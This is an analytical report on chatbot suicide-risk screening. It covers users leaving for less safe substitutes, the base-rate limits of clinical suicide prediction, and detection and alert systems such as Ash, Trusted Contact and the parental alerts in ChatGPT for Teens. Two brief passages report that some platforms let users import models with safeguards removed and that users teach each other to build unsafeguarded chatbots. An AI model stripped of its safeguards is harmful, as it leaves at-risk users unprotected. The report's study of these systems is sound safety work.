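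The report gives more reason to worry about harm on these substitutes. Many of the sites check age only with a tick box, and some offer characters built around self-harm, bullying or coercion. One platform let users import models with their safeguards removed. Several developers could read users' private conversations, including on one site that had described them as encrypted. The reporters chose which sites to examine, so their findings can't show what the average teenager encountered after leaving. Teenagers who moved to one of the safer general chatbots may well be better off.

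When the company filed for bankruptcy in October, it said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if nobody made a suitable bid, which could have displaced even more users. In December it announced that a bidder had won the auction, subject to court approval, and that the sale would not include under-18s' accounts or data. Teenagers who were still using the permitted features may therefore have to go elsewhere too.

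### Age checks and Italy's block of ChatGPT

Better measurements exist for pornography sites, although visiting them is a different activity. Since January 2023, Louisiana and more than 20 other American states have required these sites to verify visitors' ages. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in these states with a weighted mix of states without such a law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, had risen by 23.6%.

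The two sites' percentages have different bases, so they don't show directly how many people moved. The increase at the non-compliant site would equal 94% of the decrease at the other if both had started with the same number of searches, but 47% if the non-compliant site had started with half as many. Lang and colleagues think that overall consumption probably fell, so some people seem to have given up rather than moved. Others may have kept using the original site through a VPN. George Ford, who also studied these laws for the Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that searches for VPNs rose by 47% in the first week and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

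Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that searches for VPNs jumped by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day, then faded over the next three days. Use of a hard-to-block route into Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, rose by about 9% over the week.

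Kreitmeir and Raschky also followed more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. Italian developers who belonged to an organisation became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days after the block began, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky infer that people had found ways around the block. That is plausible, but other measures of the developers' output showed no significant drop, so the fall in releases may overstate how much work the block disrupted. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that developers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week, and leaves out later weeks because more people may have been bypassing the block by then.

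Neither Italian study measured moves to rival chatbots, which are easier to find now than in 2023. A block or an age check also shuts people out of an entire service. Refusing to discuss suicide methods removes only one kind of answer, so it probably drives away fewer people. A hard stop falls somewhere in between, since a user in distress loses the whole conversation.

It is unclear whether people in a suicidal crisis behave like frustrated programmers or people looking for pornography. They may have less energy to search for a substitute, or be more desperate to find one. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have followed suicidal users from one chatbot to another.

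### How screening drives people away

Some users who fear an alert may hide their suicidal thoughts, and others may leave. The company's figures may then improve because fewer users mention suicide, even though nobody is safer.

To allow for this, suppose that a share *q* of the users at risk stay but hide their distress, so that their harm remains at *h*₀. A share *d* leave as before, and those who stay and speak openly have their harm reduced to *h*ₛ. Screening then helps when:

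*d* × *h*₁ + *q* × *h*₀ + (1 − *d* − *q*) × *h*ₛ < *h*₀

Suppose 20% of the users at risk leave for a chatbot that is 1.5 times as harmful, and 30% hide their distress. If screening halves the harm to the remaining 50%, average harm across all users at risk falls by 15%. If it reduces their harm by 20%, the average doesn't change.

Safer defaults can also drive users away, but they still protect those who stay and hide their distress. Screening gives fewer users a reason to leave, because it changes nothing for most of them. However, the users it does drive away are more likely to be in danger, because they have the most to fear from an alert.

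The pornography laws suggest that checks on individuals can put off many people. The compliant site lost about half of its searches, and many of the people who left were presumably adults who could have passed the check. But an age check requires proof of identity, unlike an ordinary crisis referral. A company could probably reduce the number of users who leave by promising that a disclosure will never lead to a call to the police or a relative, if it is willing to keep that promise.

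### Would industry-wide rules help?

If every chatbot had to meet the same standard, users who left one would find similar safeguards on the next, so *h*₁ would be lower. Fewer users would have a reason to leave. Common rules would also help companies that want to restrict use. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* noted that Character AI's age limit could hurt its finances. A company is less likely to lose customers to competitors that have to impose the same limit.

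But these benefits depend on companies complying. The age-verification laws applied to a whole industry, but searches still rose for a site that ignored them. Small chatbot developers may be as hard to police as the suicide forum that Ofcom pursued for 15 months. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research firm Graphika, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that "you don't eliminate demand" and that some users were teaching each other to build chatbots without safeguards.

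*When Compliance Is Not Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón et al., 2026) points out that current rules for companion chatbots mostly require disclosures, internal protocols and documentation. A chatbot that users switch to could meet all of these requirements and still respond badly in a crisis.

Rules for the companies that train models could cover more products than rules for apps. If a company has to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, every product that runs on the model starts with that protection, even if its developer never thinks about suicide. ChatGPT's results through developer access suggest that this is possible for questions about methods. Such a rule would do less about flattery and emotional dependence, which also come from how an app is designed, and it could not stop people from altering a model they had downloaded.

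Even so, rules that cover only the large companies could prevent a good deal of harm, because most people use a popular product and may not look for an obscure one. The main danger is that the users who do look are those most at risk. In that case, *d* could be small across all users but large among the people the rules are meant to protect.

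## How well suicide can be predicted in medicine

Screening drives some users away, so it is justified only if it finds the people at risk and then helps them. Clinicians have tried to do this for decades, but people discussing the results often confuse three tasks: recognising that someone is expressing suicidal thoughts, predicting who will attempt suicide or die, and reducing deaths by acting on the prediction.

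When a patient tells a nurse that he plans to end his life, she can recognise what he has said with little difficulty. But if she predicted that he would be dead within a year, she would probably be wrong. If the clinic gave him an urgent appointment, it would still have to find out whether such appointments save lives.

### Fifty years of risk factors

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017), the largest such review, combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. Each study had followed people over time to see what predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over the 50 years.

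Prediction may still be possible. Nearly 80% of the tests used the same five broad categories of risk factor, and few studies looked at several factors together. The average study also lasted nearly ten years, so the results are little help in identifying who is in danger this week. Franklin and colleagues recommended moving from single risk factors to machine learning, which can combine hundreds of them.

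Researchers had long combined several factors into scales and statistical models that rate psychiatric patients as being at high or lower risk of suicide. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies of these tools, covering more than 315,000 people. Over about five years, 5.5% of the patients rated high-risk died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others.

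The ratings were informative, but about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide. Sensitivity (the share of true cases a test flags) was 56%, so nearly half of the deaths were among patients rated lower risk. Specificity (the share of non-cases a test does not flag) was 79%. Ratings in studies published since 2000 predicted suicide no better than those in older studies.

A risk rating can look less accurate than it is if clinicians act on it, because some high-risk patients may have survived thanks to extra care. Large and colleagues could not measure this effect. On the other hand, they found signs that studies with stronger results were more likely to be published. Correcting for this lowered their estimate of high-risk patients' odds of suicide from 4.8 to 3.2 times those of other patients.

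### Why rare outcomes are hard to predict

A clinician deciding what to do about a flagged patient needs to know the test's positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are actual cases. In *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, Carter, Milner and colleagues (2017) estimated this value at 5.5% for suicide and 26% for self-harm, using 70 studies of questionnaires, biological tests and statistical scales.

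In the better-quality studies, only 16% of the patients flagged as at risk of self-harm went on to harm themselves. About the same share of all patients treated in hospital for self-harm repeat it within a year, so clinicians may have learned almost nothing from a flag.

The main obstacle is the low base rate, meaning that few people in the group being tested die by suicide. Carter and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation by Alex Pokorny, who studied psychiatric inpatients with a suicide rate of 500 per 100,000 a year. Pokorny imagined a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 100,000 patients, it would correctly flag 495 of the 500 who would die by suicide but wrongly flag 995 of the other 99,500, so only a third of the flags would be right. With a more realistic sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 90%, about 2% would be right.

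### What machine learning changed

Machine learning has not solved this problem. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies of more than 14 million people. Most models had good overall accuracy, scoring at least 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But for most models, no more than 1% of the people they flagged died by suicide.

These results are compatible because overall accuracy usually measures how well a model ranks people. A score of 0.80 typically means that if we randomly pick one person who will die by suicide and one who won't, there is an 80% chance that the model gives the first a higher risk score. When thousands of people survive for each one who dies, even a good ranking puts many people who will survive near the top.

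*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large review, covers 53 studies and 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of people over time, the models flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and 5% of those who didn't. Of the people flagged, 6% died by suicide, even though the suicide rate in these studies was fairly high, at 0.7% a year. Spittal and colleagues found the models no better than older risk scales.

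Reported predictive values were much higher for some individual models, often because of how the researchers chose their subjects. If half the people in a study have harmed themselves, a flag will usually be right, but the same model's flags will be right much less often in a clinic where only one patient in fifty has. The evidence is also poor overall, with Spittal and colleagues judging only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

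They calculated how one hypothetical model would perform in different groups. The model is ten times as likely to flag a true case as it is to flag anyone else, which is slightly better than the average for the models they reviewed.

| Group | Outcome within a year | Base rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | Suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| People discharged from a psychiatric hospital | Suicide | 0.5% | 4.8% |
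| General population | Self-harm | 1.5% | 13% |
| People discharged after treatment for self-harm | Suicide | 2% | 17% |
| People discharged from a psychiatric hospital | Self-harm | 6.5% | 41% |
| People discharged after treatment for self-harm | Self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The same model's predictions are right one time in a thousand in the first group, where most chatbot users belong, and two-thirds of the time in the last group.

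A year is also a long time to monitor someone. Only about 2.1% of people who leave a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within four weeks, so the model's flags would be right about 18% of the time over that period, compared with 41% over a year. *Suicide risk assessment among psychiatric inpatients* found a similar problem in hospitals. High-risk ratings had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 84%, but only 0.43% of patients rated high-risk died by suicide.

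Clinicians' own judgement is also a weak predictor of suicide attempts. *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report* followed 1,818 patients, of whom about 13% attempted suicide within a month. On the ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance, clinicians scored 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 for attempts within six months.

### Why English guidance rejects risk scores

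The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, told clinicians in 2022 not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also told them not to use these tools, or a rating of low, medium or high risk, to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. Instead, it advised them to ask what each patient needs and how to keep them safe.

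NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) extends this approach to all mental health practitioners. About 17 people die by suicide in the UK every day, and five of them are in contact with mental health services. Staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England takes this "low-risk paradox" as proof that risk categories don't work.

That figure alone can't prove it, because we also need to know what share of all patients were rated low risk. If staff rated 95% of patients as low or no risk, and these patients accounted for 80% of the deaths, the other 5% had nearly five times the risk of those rated low or no risk. The ratings would be informative but, as in Rose's heart disease example, a service that helped only the high-risk patients would still miss most of the people who died.

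The evidence behind NICE's advice is also thin. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies. Both compared assessments by different kinds of staff, and neither compared using a risk assessment with not using one. The committee therefore relied mostly on its members' experience. It decided not to call for more research on machine learning, because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice.

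*Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, by Seyedsalehi and Fazel, criticises NICE for drawing firm conclusions from little evidence. Their criticism of the review is fair, but the much larger study by Spittal and colleagues has since supported NICE's conclusion about accuracy. Spittal and colleagues also assessed the models against 12 standard principles for a screening programme. The models met one and partly met another.

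Part of NICE's objection doesn't apply to chatbots. The committee worried that services would use a low score to deny someone care, but a chatbot company could use a high score to offer extra help while keeping the same basic protection for everyone else. Spittal and colleagues recommend a needs assessment and effective aftercare for every patient whom hospitals treat for self-harm. That resembles a default for everyone in a group already known to be at risk.

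### What favours screening

Prediction can be useful even if most flags are wrong. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018), Gregory Simon and colleagues built models from American health records and depression questionnaires. The 5% of visits to mental health specialists with the highest risk scores preceded 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths.

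Among patients with these scores, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. If a programme halved those risks, it would prevent one attempt for every 37 people treated and one death for about every 770. It would be hard to justify a compulsory hospital stay for that benefit, but it would be an excellent result for a phone call that did no harm. The programme would also prevent nearly a quarter of all suicides among the patients in the study, which is more than most defaults could realistically prevent.

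A simulation that Spittal and colleagues discuss supports this reasoning. At a specificity of 95%, a test needed a sensitivity of only 17% for follow-up contact to be worth its cost, and 36% for cognitive behavioural therapy. The models in their review had an average sensitivity of 45%. Spittal and colleagues reply that most of the people who went on to die would still get no help because the test would not flag them. This is a good reason not to rely on screening alone, but it doesn't show that helping the people who are flagged is a waste.

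The tools may also improve. Kessler and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide prediction models*, accept that existing tools are "suboptimal" but don't conclude that researchers should give up. Clinicians can also ask about suicide without much fear of making things worse. According to NHS England, talking about it openly doesn't give people the idea, and many find it a relief.

The strongest evidence for acting on an algorithm comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses one to find the 0.1% of its patients at highest risk and asks clinicians to review their care. In 2021 John McCarthy and colleagues found that the programme was associated with more outpatient appointments, more safety plans and slightly fewer recorded suicide attempts. They detected no fall in suicides, but suicide is rare enough that a modest benefit would be easy to miss.

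### What happened when hospitals acted on screening

The ED-SAFE study tested what screening adds to ordinary care in eight American emergency departments. The departments first gave their usual care, then began asking every patient about suicide. In the third and last phase, patients who screened positive also got a further assessment from a doctor, a safety plan and phone calls over the following year.

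Screening every patient identified more people at risk. Edwin Boudreaux and colleagues reported in 2016 that the share of visits in which staff detected a suicide risk roughly doubled over the study, from 2.9% to 5.7%. But in 2017 Ivan Miller and colleagues found that screening alone made little difference to later suicide attempts. Of the 1,376 patients they followed for a year, 23% of those in the first phase attempted suicide, compared with 21% in the second and 18% in the third. The difference between the first two phases could easily be due to chance.

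It therefore seems that the phone calls and safety plans helped, and that finding people at risk did not help on its own. ED-SAFE was not a randomised trial, so something else might have changed between phases, and it was too small to measure an effect on deaths. A successor study, ED-SAFE 2, tried to improve screening and safety planning. Before the changes, 21% of patients died by suicide or needed urgent care for suicidal behaviour or thoughts. This share did not fall while the departments were introducing the changes, but it fell to 15% once they were established.

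These results come from people who had already gone to hospital, and the help included conversations with staff. A chatbot company would be more likely to send automatic messages, and a large trial of a similar approach had a worse result.

Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, 2022) used routine depression questionnaires to find outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts. They randomly assigned 18,882 of them to three groups. One group got only usual care. The second was also offered care management, in which staff checked patients' risk and encouraged follow-up treatment. The third was offered online training in four skills, including mindfulness and paced breathing, from dialectical behaviour therapy, a talking therapy for people with intense emotions. Both programmes ran for up to a year, mostly through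 online messages.

The table shows what happened over 18 months. In the last column, 1 means the same risk as usual care.

| Group | Patients analysed | Patients who harmed themselves, including deaths | Relative risk over time (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 | 1 |
| Care management | 6,230 | 172 | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

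Care management had no detectable benefit, and patients who were offered skills training harmed themselves more often. The evidence of harm is fairly weak, because the confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and the increase was not statistically significant for severe self-harm or for a broader definition that included injuries doctors had not recorded as self-harm. Part of the difference might come from what patients told their doctors. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a friendly automatic message is harmless.

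The trial tested the effect of offering help. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the plan for the trial, explains that the researchers assigned every eligible patient automatically and compared whole groups, whether or not patients accepted the offer. Only 31% of patients actively took part in care management and 39% in skills training, so the trial is a poor test of the therapy but a good guide to what happens when an organisation contacts people who didn't ask for help.

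The Suicide Prevention Resource Center notes in *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* that all the patients could already see mental health specialists. The programmes might do more for people who have no specialist to see, including some chatbot users. Psychiatric News (2022) reported that Simon and colleagues said their findings "do not argue against systematic efforts" to identify people at risk, only against these low-intensity programmes.

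The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American doctors on prevention, has neither recommended nor advised against screening for suicide risk. It found too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms for children and adolescents in October 2022, and reached the same conclusion for adults in June 2023. The panel does recommend screening everyone aged 12 or over for depression. Clinics often do this with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm.

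### A billion users

A chatbot has far more users than any clinic has patients, and most of those users are at much lower risk. If a chatbot has one billion users and their suicide rate is 9 per 100,000 a year, close to the worldwide rate, about 90,000 of them will die by suicide each year, or roughly 1,700 a week, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

Suppose the company has a test that predicts who will die by suicide that week, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The test finds about 1,400 of those 1,700 people. It also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or 10 million people. About one flag in 7,200 is correct.

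If *p* is the base rate, the positive predictive value is:

sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The table compares this test with one that looks for users who express suicidal planning or intent. The table uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users do so each week, which comes to 1.5 million people. The sensitivity is 80% throughout.

| What the test looks for | True cases in a week | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
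|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death that week | 1,700 | 99% | 1,400 | 10 million | 1 in 7,200 |
| Death that week | 1,700 | 99.9% | 1,400 | 1 million | 1 in 720 |
| Expressed planning or intent | 1.5 million | 99% | 1.2 million | 10 million | 11% |
| Expressed planning or intent | 1.5 million | 99.9% | 1.2 million | 1 million | 55% |

The imaginary test for deaths is far better than anything in medicine. It is 80 times as likely to flag a true case as to flag anyone else, compared with about ten times for the models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed. A test with a more realistic sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 95% would flag 50 million people a week, and one flag in 58,000 would be right. For half the flags to be right, a test with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.9999%.

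False positives also accumulate when a test is repeated every week. If errors were independent from week to week, a test with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 41% of users at least once in a year, and one with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag 5%. In practice, the test would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists, so both shares would be smaller.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. A test whose alarms are right 11% of the time may be good enough to prompt a gentle question, but it is nowhere near good enough to justify a police visit or a call to a relative, because those can do harm.

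### Why an expression is easier to detect than a death

Expressions of planning or intent are nearly 900 times as common in a week as deaths, which explains part of the difference. Detecting them is also a different kind of task, because when someone writes that they are planning to end their life, the evidence is already in the message. Two clinicians can read it and agree on what it means, and a developer can collect thousands of such messages, label them and correct a classifier's mistakes.

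Whether someone dies by suicide next week depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as a quarrel, a night of drinking or a friend's phone call. Some people act within minutes of first thinking of suicide, so there may be no plan to detect. A chatbot company also rarely learns which of its users have died, so it can't easily find out when its predictions were wrong.

The two tasks are harder to separate when people only hint. Saltz and Leibowicz list some indirect signs, including feeling like a burden and feeling disconnected from other people. The more a classifier relies on these signs, the more it is inferring the person's state of mind instead of recognising what they have said. Its specificity is then likely to fall, because many people who feel this way are not suicidal.

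Recognising that someone has expressed suicidal thoughts doesn't reveal whether they will die by suicide, either. In 2013 Simon and colleagues compared outpatients' answers to the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm with what happened over the next year. Of those who had such thoughts nearly every day, about 4% attempted suicide and 0.3% died by suicide. Both figures were about ten times as high as for people who reported no such thoughts, but almost everyone who reported having the thoughts survived. In 2019 Catherine McHugh and colleagues combined studies and found that only about 41% of the people who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts when researchers or clinicians assessed them.

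If the 1.5 million users who express planning or intent had the same 0.3% yearly risk, about 90 of them would die in a given week, or 5% of all the deaths among users. With the yearly risk of 1.5% to 2% that Litman's estimate implies, between 430 and 580 would die, or up to a third of all the deaths. The true share could be higher, because people are probably in most danger around the time they talk about a plan. But at any of these rates, a system that detected every explicit statement would still miss most of the users who die.

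Someone who tells a chatbot they are planning their own death needs a careful reply whether or not they would go through with it, so a company can respond without predicting what they will do. Doctors similarly treat a patient's pain without first working out whether the cause is fatal.

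## How well chatbot systems detect and act on risk

A company that wants to respond to users who write about suicide has to notice the message, judge how serious it is and then do something useful. Its system can fail at any of these steps, and a better AI model would fix only some of the failures.

### The steps in a detection system

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ways that Ash, a mental health support chatbot from the American company Slingshot AI, checks for risk. Slingshot trained the conversational model to recognise talk of suicide or self-injury and point the user to a crisis line. A separate classifier runs alongside the model and analyses only what the user writes.

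The classifier uses a fast program to flag any message that may be about self-harm, then a slower language model to check the flagged messages. If the check confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and the system monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

Screening messages in two stages saves money. When Krishnan and colleagues had a small language model grade posts from a suicide forum, it cost $1.05 per 1,000 posts. At that price, checking a billion messages would cost about $1 million, so it makes sense to use a cheaper filter first to discard most of the messages about unrelated topics such as recipes and spreadsheets.

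Classifiers usually produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold score at which the system acts. The company can set a different threshold for each action. A fairly low score might be enough to show a banner, while messaging a relative might require a much higher score and a person's approval.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's system can go on to involve someone outside the conversation. On 7 May 2026 the company began to introduce the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. After that, the system works in four steps:

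1. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for signs of a serious safety concern.
2. If they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the trusted contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message.

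The message to the trusted contact says only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asks them to check in. It includes none of the chat. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers don't get the conversation unless ChatGPT has first warned the user. The sample message on that page also tells the contact that the system may have misread the conversation.

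This design addresses several objections to alerts. In particular, the user knows when one may be coming and can make the call first.

But an hour is too long for people who act within minutes of first thinking of suicide. OpenAI warns that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be reachable. The feature is more likely to help someone whose crisis builds over days.

The feature doesn't work in the shared workspaces that OpenAI sells to businesses and universities, so it can't help a student who confides in ChatGPT through a university workspace. OpenAI's announcement in May said the system looked for talk of self-harm, but the help page now mentions only suicide. If the help page is accurate, non-suicidal self-injury may not lead to an alert.

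Human review is practical partly because users have to opt in. If 1.8 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 7,500 full-time reviewers, even with no false alarms. If one in a hundred of those people had a trusted contact, 75 reviewers would be enough. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have signed up or how many alerts it has sent.

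### Alerts to parents and the problem of age

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025 and added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026. To receive alerts, a parent has to create an account and link it to the teenager's, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Teenagers whose parents haven't done this still get the teen version of ChatGPT, but nobody gets an alert.

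Many parents may never link an account. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* says that parental controls, particularly on social media, don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. If one teenager in five has a linked parent and the system catches 80% of the conversations that should lead to an alert, parents would hear about 16% of them. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 20%, while doubling the share of teenagers with a linked parent would raise it to 32%.

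Teen safeguards also depend on ChatGPT treating the user as a teenager. The age-prediction model needs time to gather evidence, and OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Until then, users get some added protections, but these are weaker than the teen version's. A 15-year-old who signs up as an adult may therefore spend up to two weeks without the full safeguards, even if the model works as OpenAI intends.

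### What other companies do

Other large companies have described arrangements that mostly stay within the conversation, such as Anthropic's helpline banner and Google's redirection of Gemini users to crisis resources.

In August 2025 Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers, and to direct them to expert resources instead. That rule depends on age and topic, so Meta doesn't have to estimate how much danger a particular teenager is in. Character.AI added a pop-up in 2024 that shows a crisis line when a user's message contains certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. Phrase matching is predictable and takes little computing power, but it misses anyone who uses different words.

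It is hard to say which of these systems detects risk best, because none of the companies appears to publish the sensitivity and specificity of the detector it runs on live conversations.

### What 20,000 real conversations showed

Slingshot has released more evidence than most companies. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations between Ash and users who had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, which stood to benefit from a good result.

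An AI judge, separate from the app's own classifier, assessed each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists reviewed every conversation that the judge flagged but the classifier had missed. The table shows the results for the two batches.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags needed from the judge's four runs | 1 | 3 |
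| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also flagged by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed cases in which the user got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, but the conversational model gave the user crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury. In one, the user promised to contact another person but got no hotline number. In another, Ash calmed the user without mentioning any resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. It's not clear that a hotline number would have improved that reply.

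The classifier did noticeably worse than the model it was meant to back up. Psychologists did not review the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged. Even if all of them were real cases, the classifier caught only 85% of the real cases that the judge flagged. If half were real, it caught 74%.

Context from earlier messages may be one reason. One user explained a private code for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, then used only the code in later messages. The classifier did not flag those messages, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and gave the user crisis resources.

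Because the judge might have missed cases too, psychologists also reviewed 600 random conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had found. Six conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

Stamatis and colleagues calculate from this that Ash failed to respond to risk in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sampled conversations involved any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash missed half of them. Six cases are too few to rule that out. The 77 replies out of 80 are better evidence that the model usually responds.

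Ash's results may also not carry over to general chatbots, because Ash is unusually cautious. In a test of 30 questions about suicide, it directly answered those that clinicians considered least risky only 5% of the time, whereas three versions of GPT-5 always did. People who open a mental health app may accept being asked why they want to know, but people using a general chatbot for schoolwork would probably find it tiresome.

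### How many false alarms to accept

A company that lowers its threshold for flagging users catches more real cases but also flags more people who are not at risk. OpenAI accepts some false positives to achieve useful recall, also called sensitivity.

OpenAI is right about this. When only a tiny share of conversations involve suicide, a threshold strict enough to remove nearly all false alarms will usually also miss many real cases. But OpenAI's statement would be true whether one in ten of its system's flags were wrong or nine in ten, and the company hasn't said which is closer to the actual rate.

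The study of Ash is a rare account of how an organisation chose when to send conversations for human review. In September, one flag from the judge was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. Five out of six conversations they reviewed contained no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The psychologists couldn't keep up, so in December Stamatis and colleagues required three flags out of four, and the share of false alarms fell to about half.

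The stricter threshold seems to have had very little downside. If Stamatis and colleagues had used it in September, the judge would have flagged 258 conversations instead of 576, and the psychologists would still have found all three users who got no crisis resources. They know this only because they had already checked the conversations below the new threshold. A company that never checks those conversations can't tell whether a stricter setting is harmless or leaves mistakes undetected.

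In the random sample, the judge flagged 11 conversations, and six of those flags were correct. In a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of planning or intent. If the judge made errors at the same rates among all ChatGPT users, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

### Hints and passive statements

Systems are worst at statements that fall between ordinary sadness and a plan. Krishnan and colleagues found that posts expressing hopelessness or a passive wish not to exist were the hardest for every method they tried, with none scoring above about 0.32 out of 1.

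OpenAI's moderation tool tended to overrate severity. The psychiatrist had reserved the most severe category for a recent or imminent attempt, but the tool put 21 of the 54 posts that showed passive suicidal thoughts into it, along with 69 of the 123 that showed active suicidal thoughts but no attempt. Krishnan and colleagues then tested it on 405 short statements written by a clinician. Its score for separating higher from lower severity fell from 0.86 to little more than 0.40, again because it rated milder statements as too severe.

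In an ordinary conversation, a system may also miss a hint, as in the test Hanson described. Passive statements can therefore lead to both missed risk and false alarms. A company that used the moderation tool's score to decide when to call a parent would often call about ordinary despair.

Newer and larger models were not consistently better at grading severity. On the forum posts, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, but GPT-5.5 was best at ranking the short statements by severity. Long, rambling posts may be harder to grade, or the models may have reached the limit of what anyone can tell from a single post.

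The second explanation is plausible because the answers counted as correct were one psychiatrist's opinions. Two other psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts and never differed from the original rating by more than one level, but one level separates a passive wish from active planning. The exact scores are also rather unstable because there were only 54 passive posts.

Companies have made more progress with explicit statements. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that leading chatbots had improved at handling explicit content about suicide and self-harm but still could not deal safely with the full range of teenagers' mental health conditions.

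### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

The most detailed outside test of OpenAI's whole system is the October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's testers ran a set of prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, they confirmed that their accounts had the new mode and ran the same prompts again.

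The testers posed as teenagers struggling with self-harm, suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, psychosis or mania, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). Some of the safeguards worked. ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm, and Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told NPR that the chatbot's replies in a crisis were generally shorter and more substantive than before.

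ChatGPT was much less reliable at sending teenagers to other people for help, and missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. The institute expects a chatbot to respond correctly at least 95% of the time to each of five kinds of severe harm, and ChatGPT fell short on three. Some protections had worsened since the launch.

The alerts to parents performed even worse. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on them, in conversations lasting up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert.

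Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that 450 test prompts produced two parent alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. Neither alert was repeated when the sensitive conversations continued.

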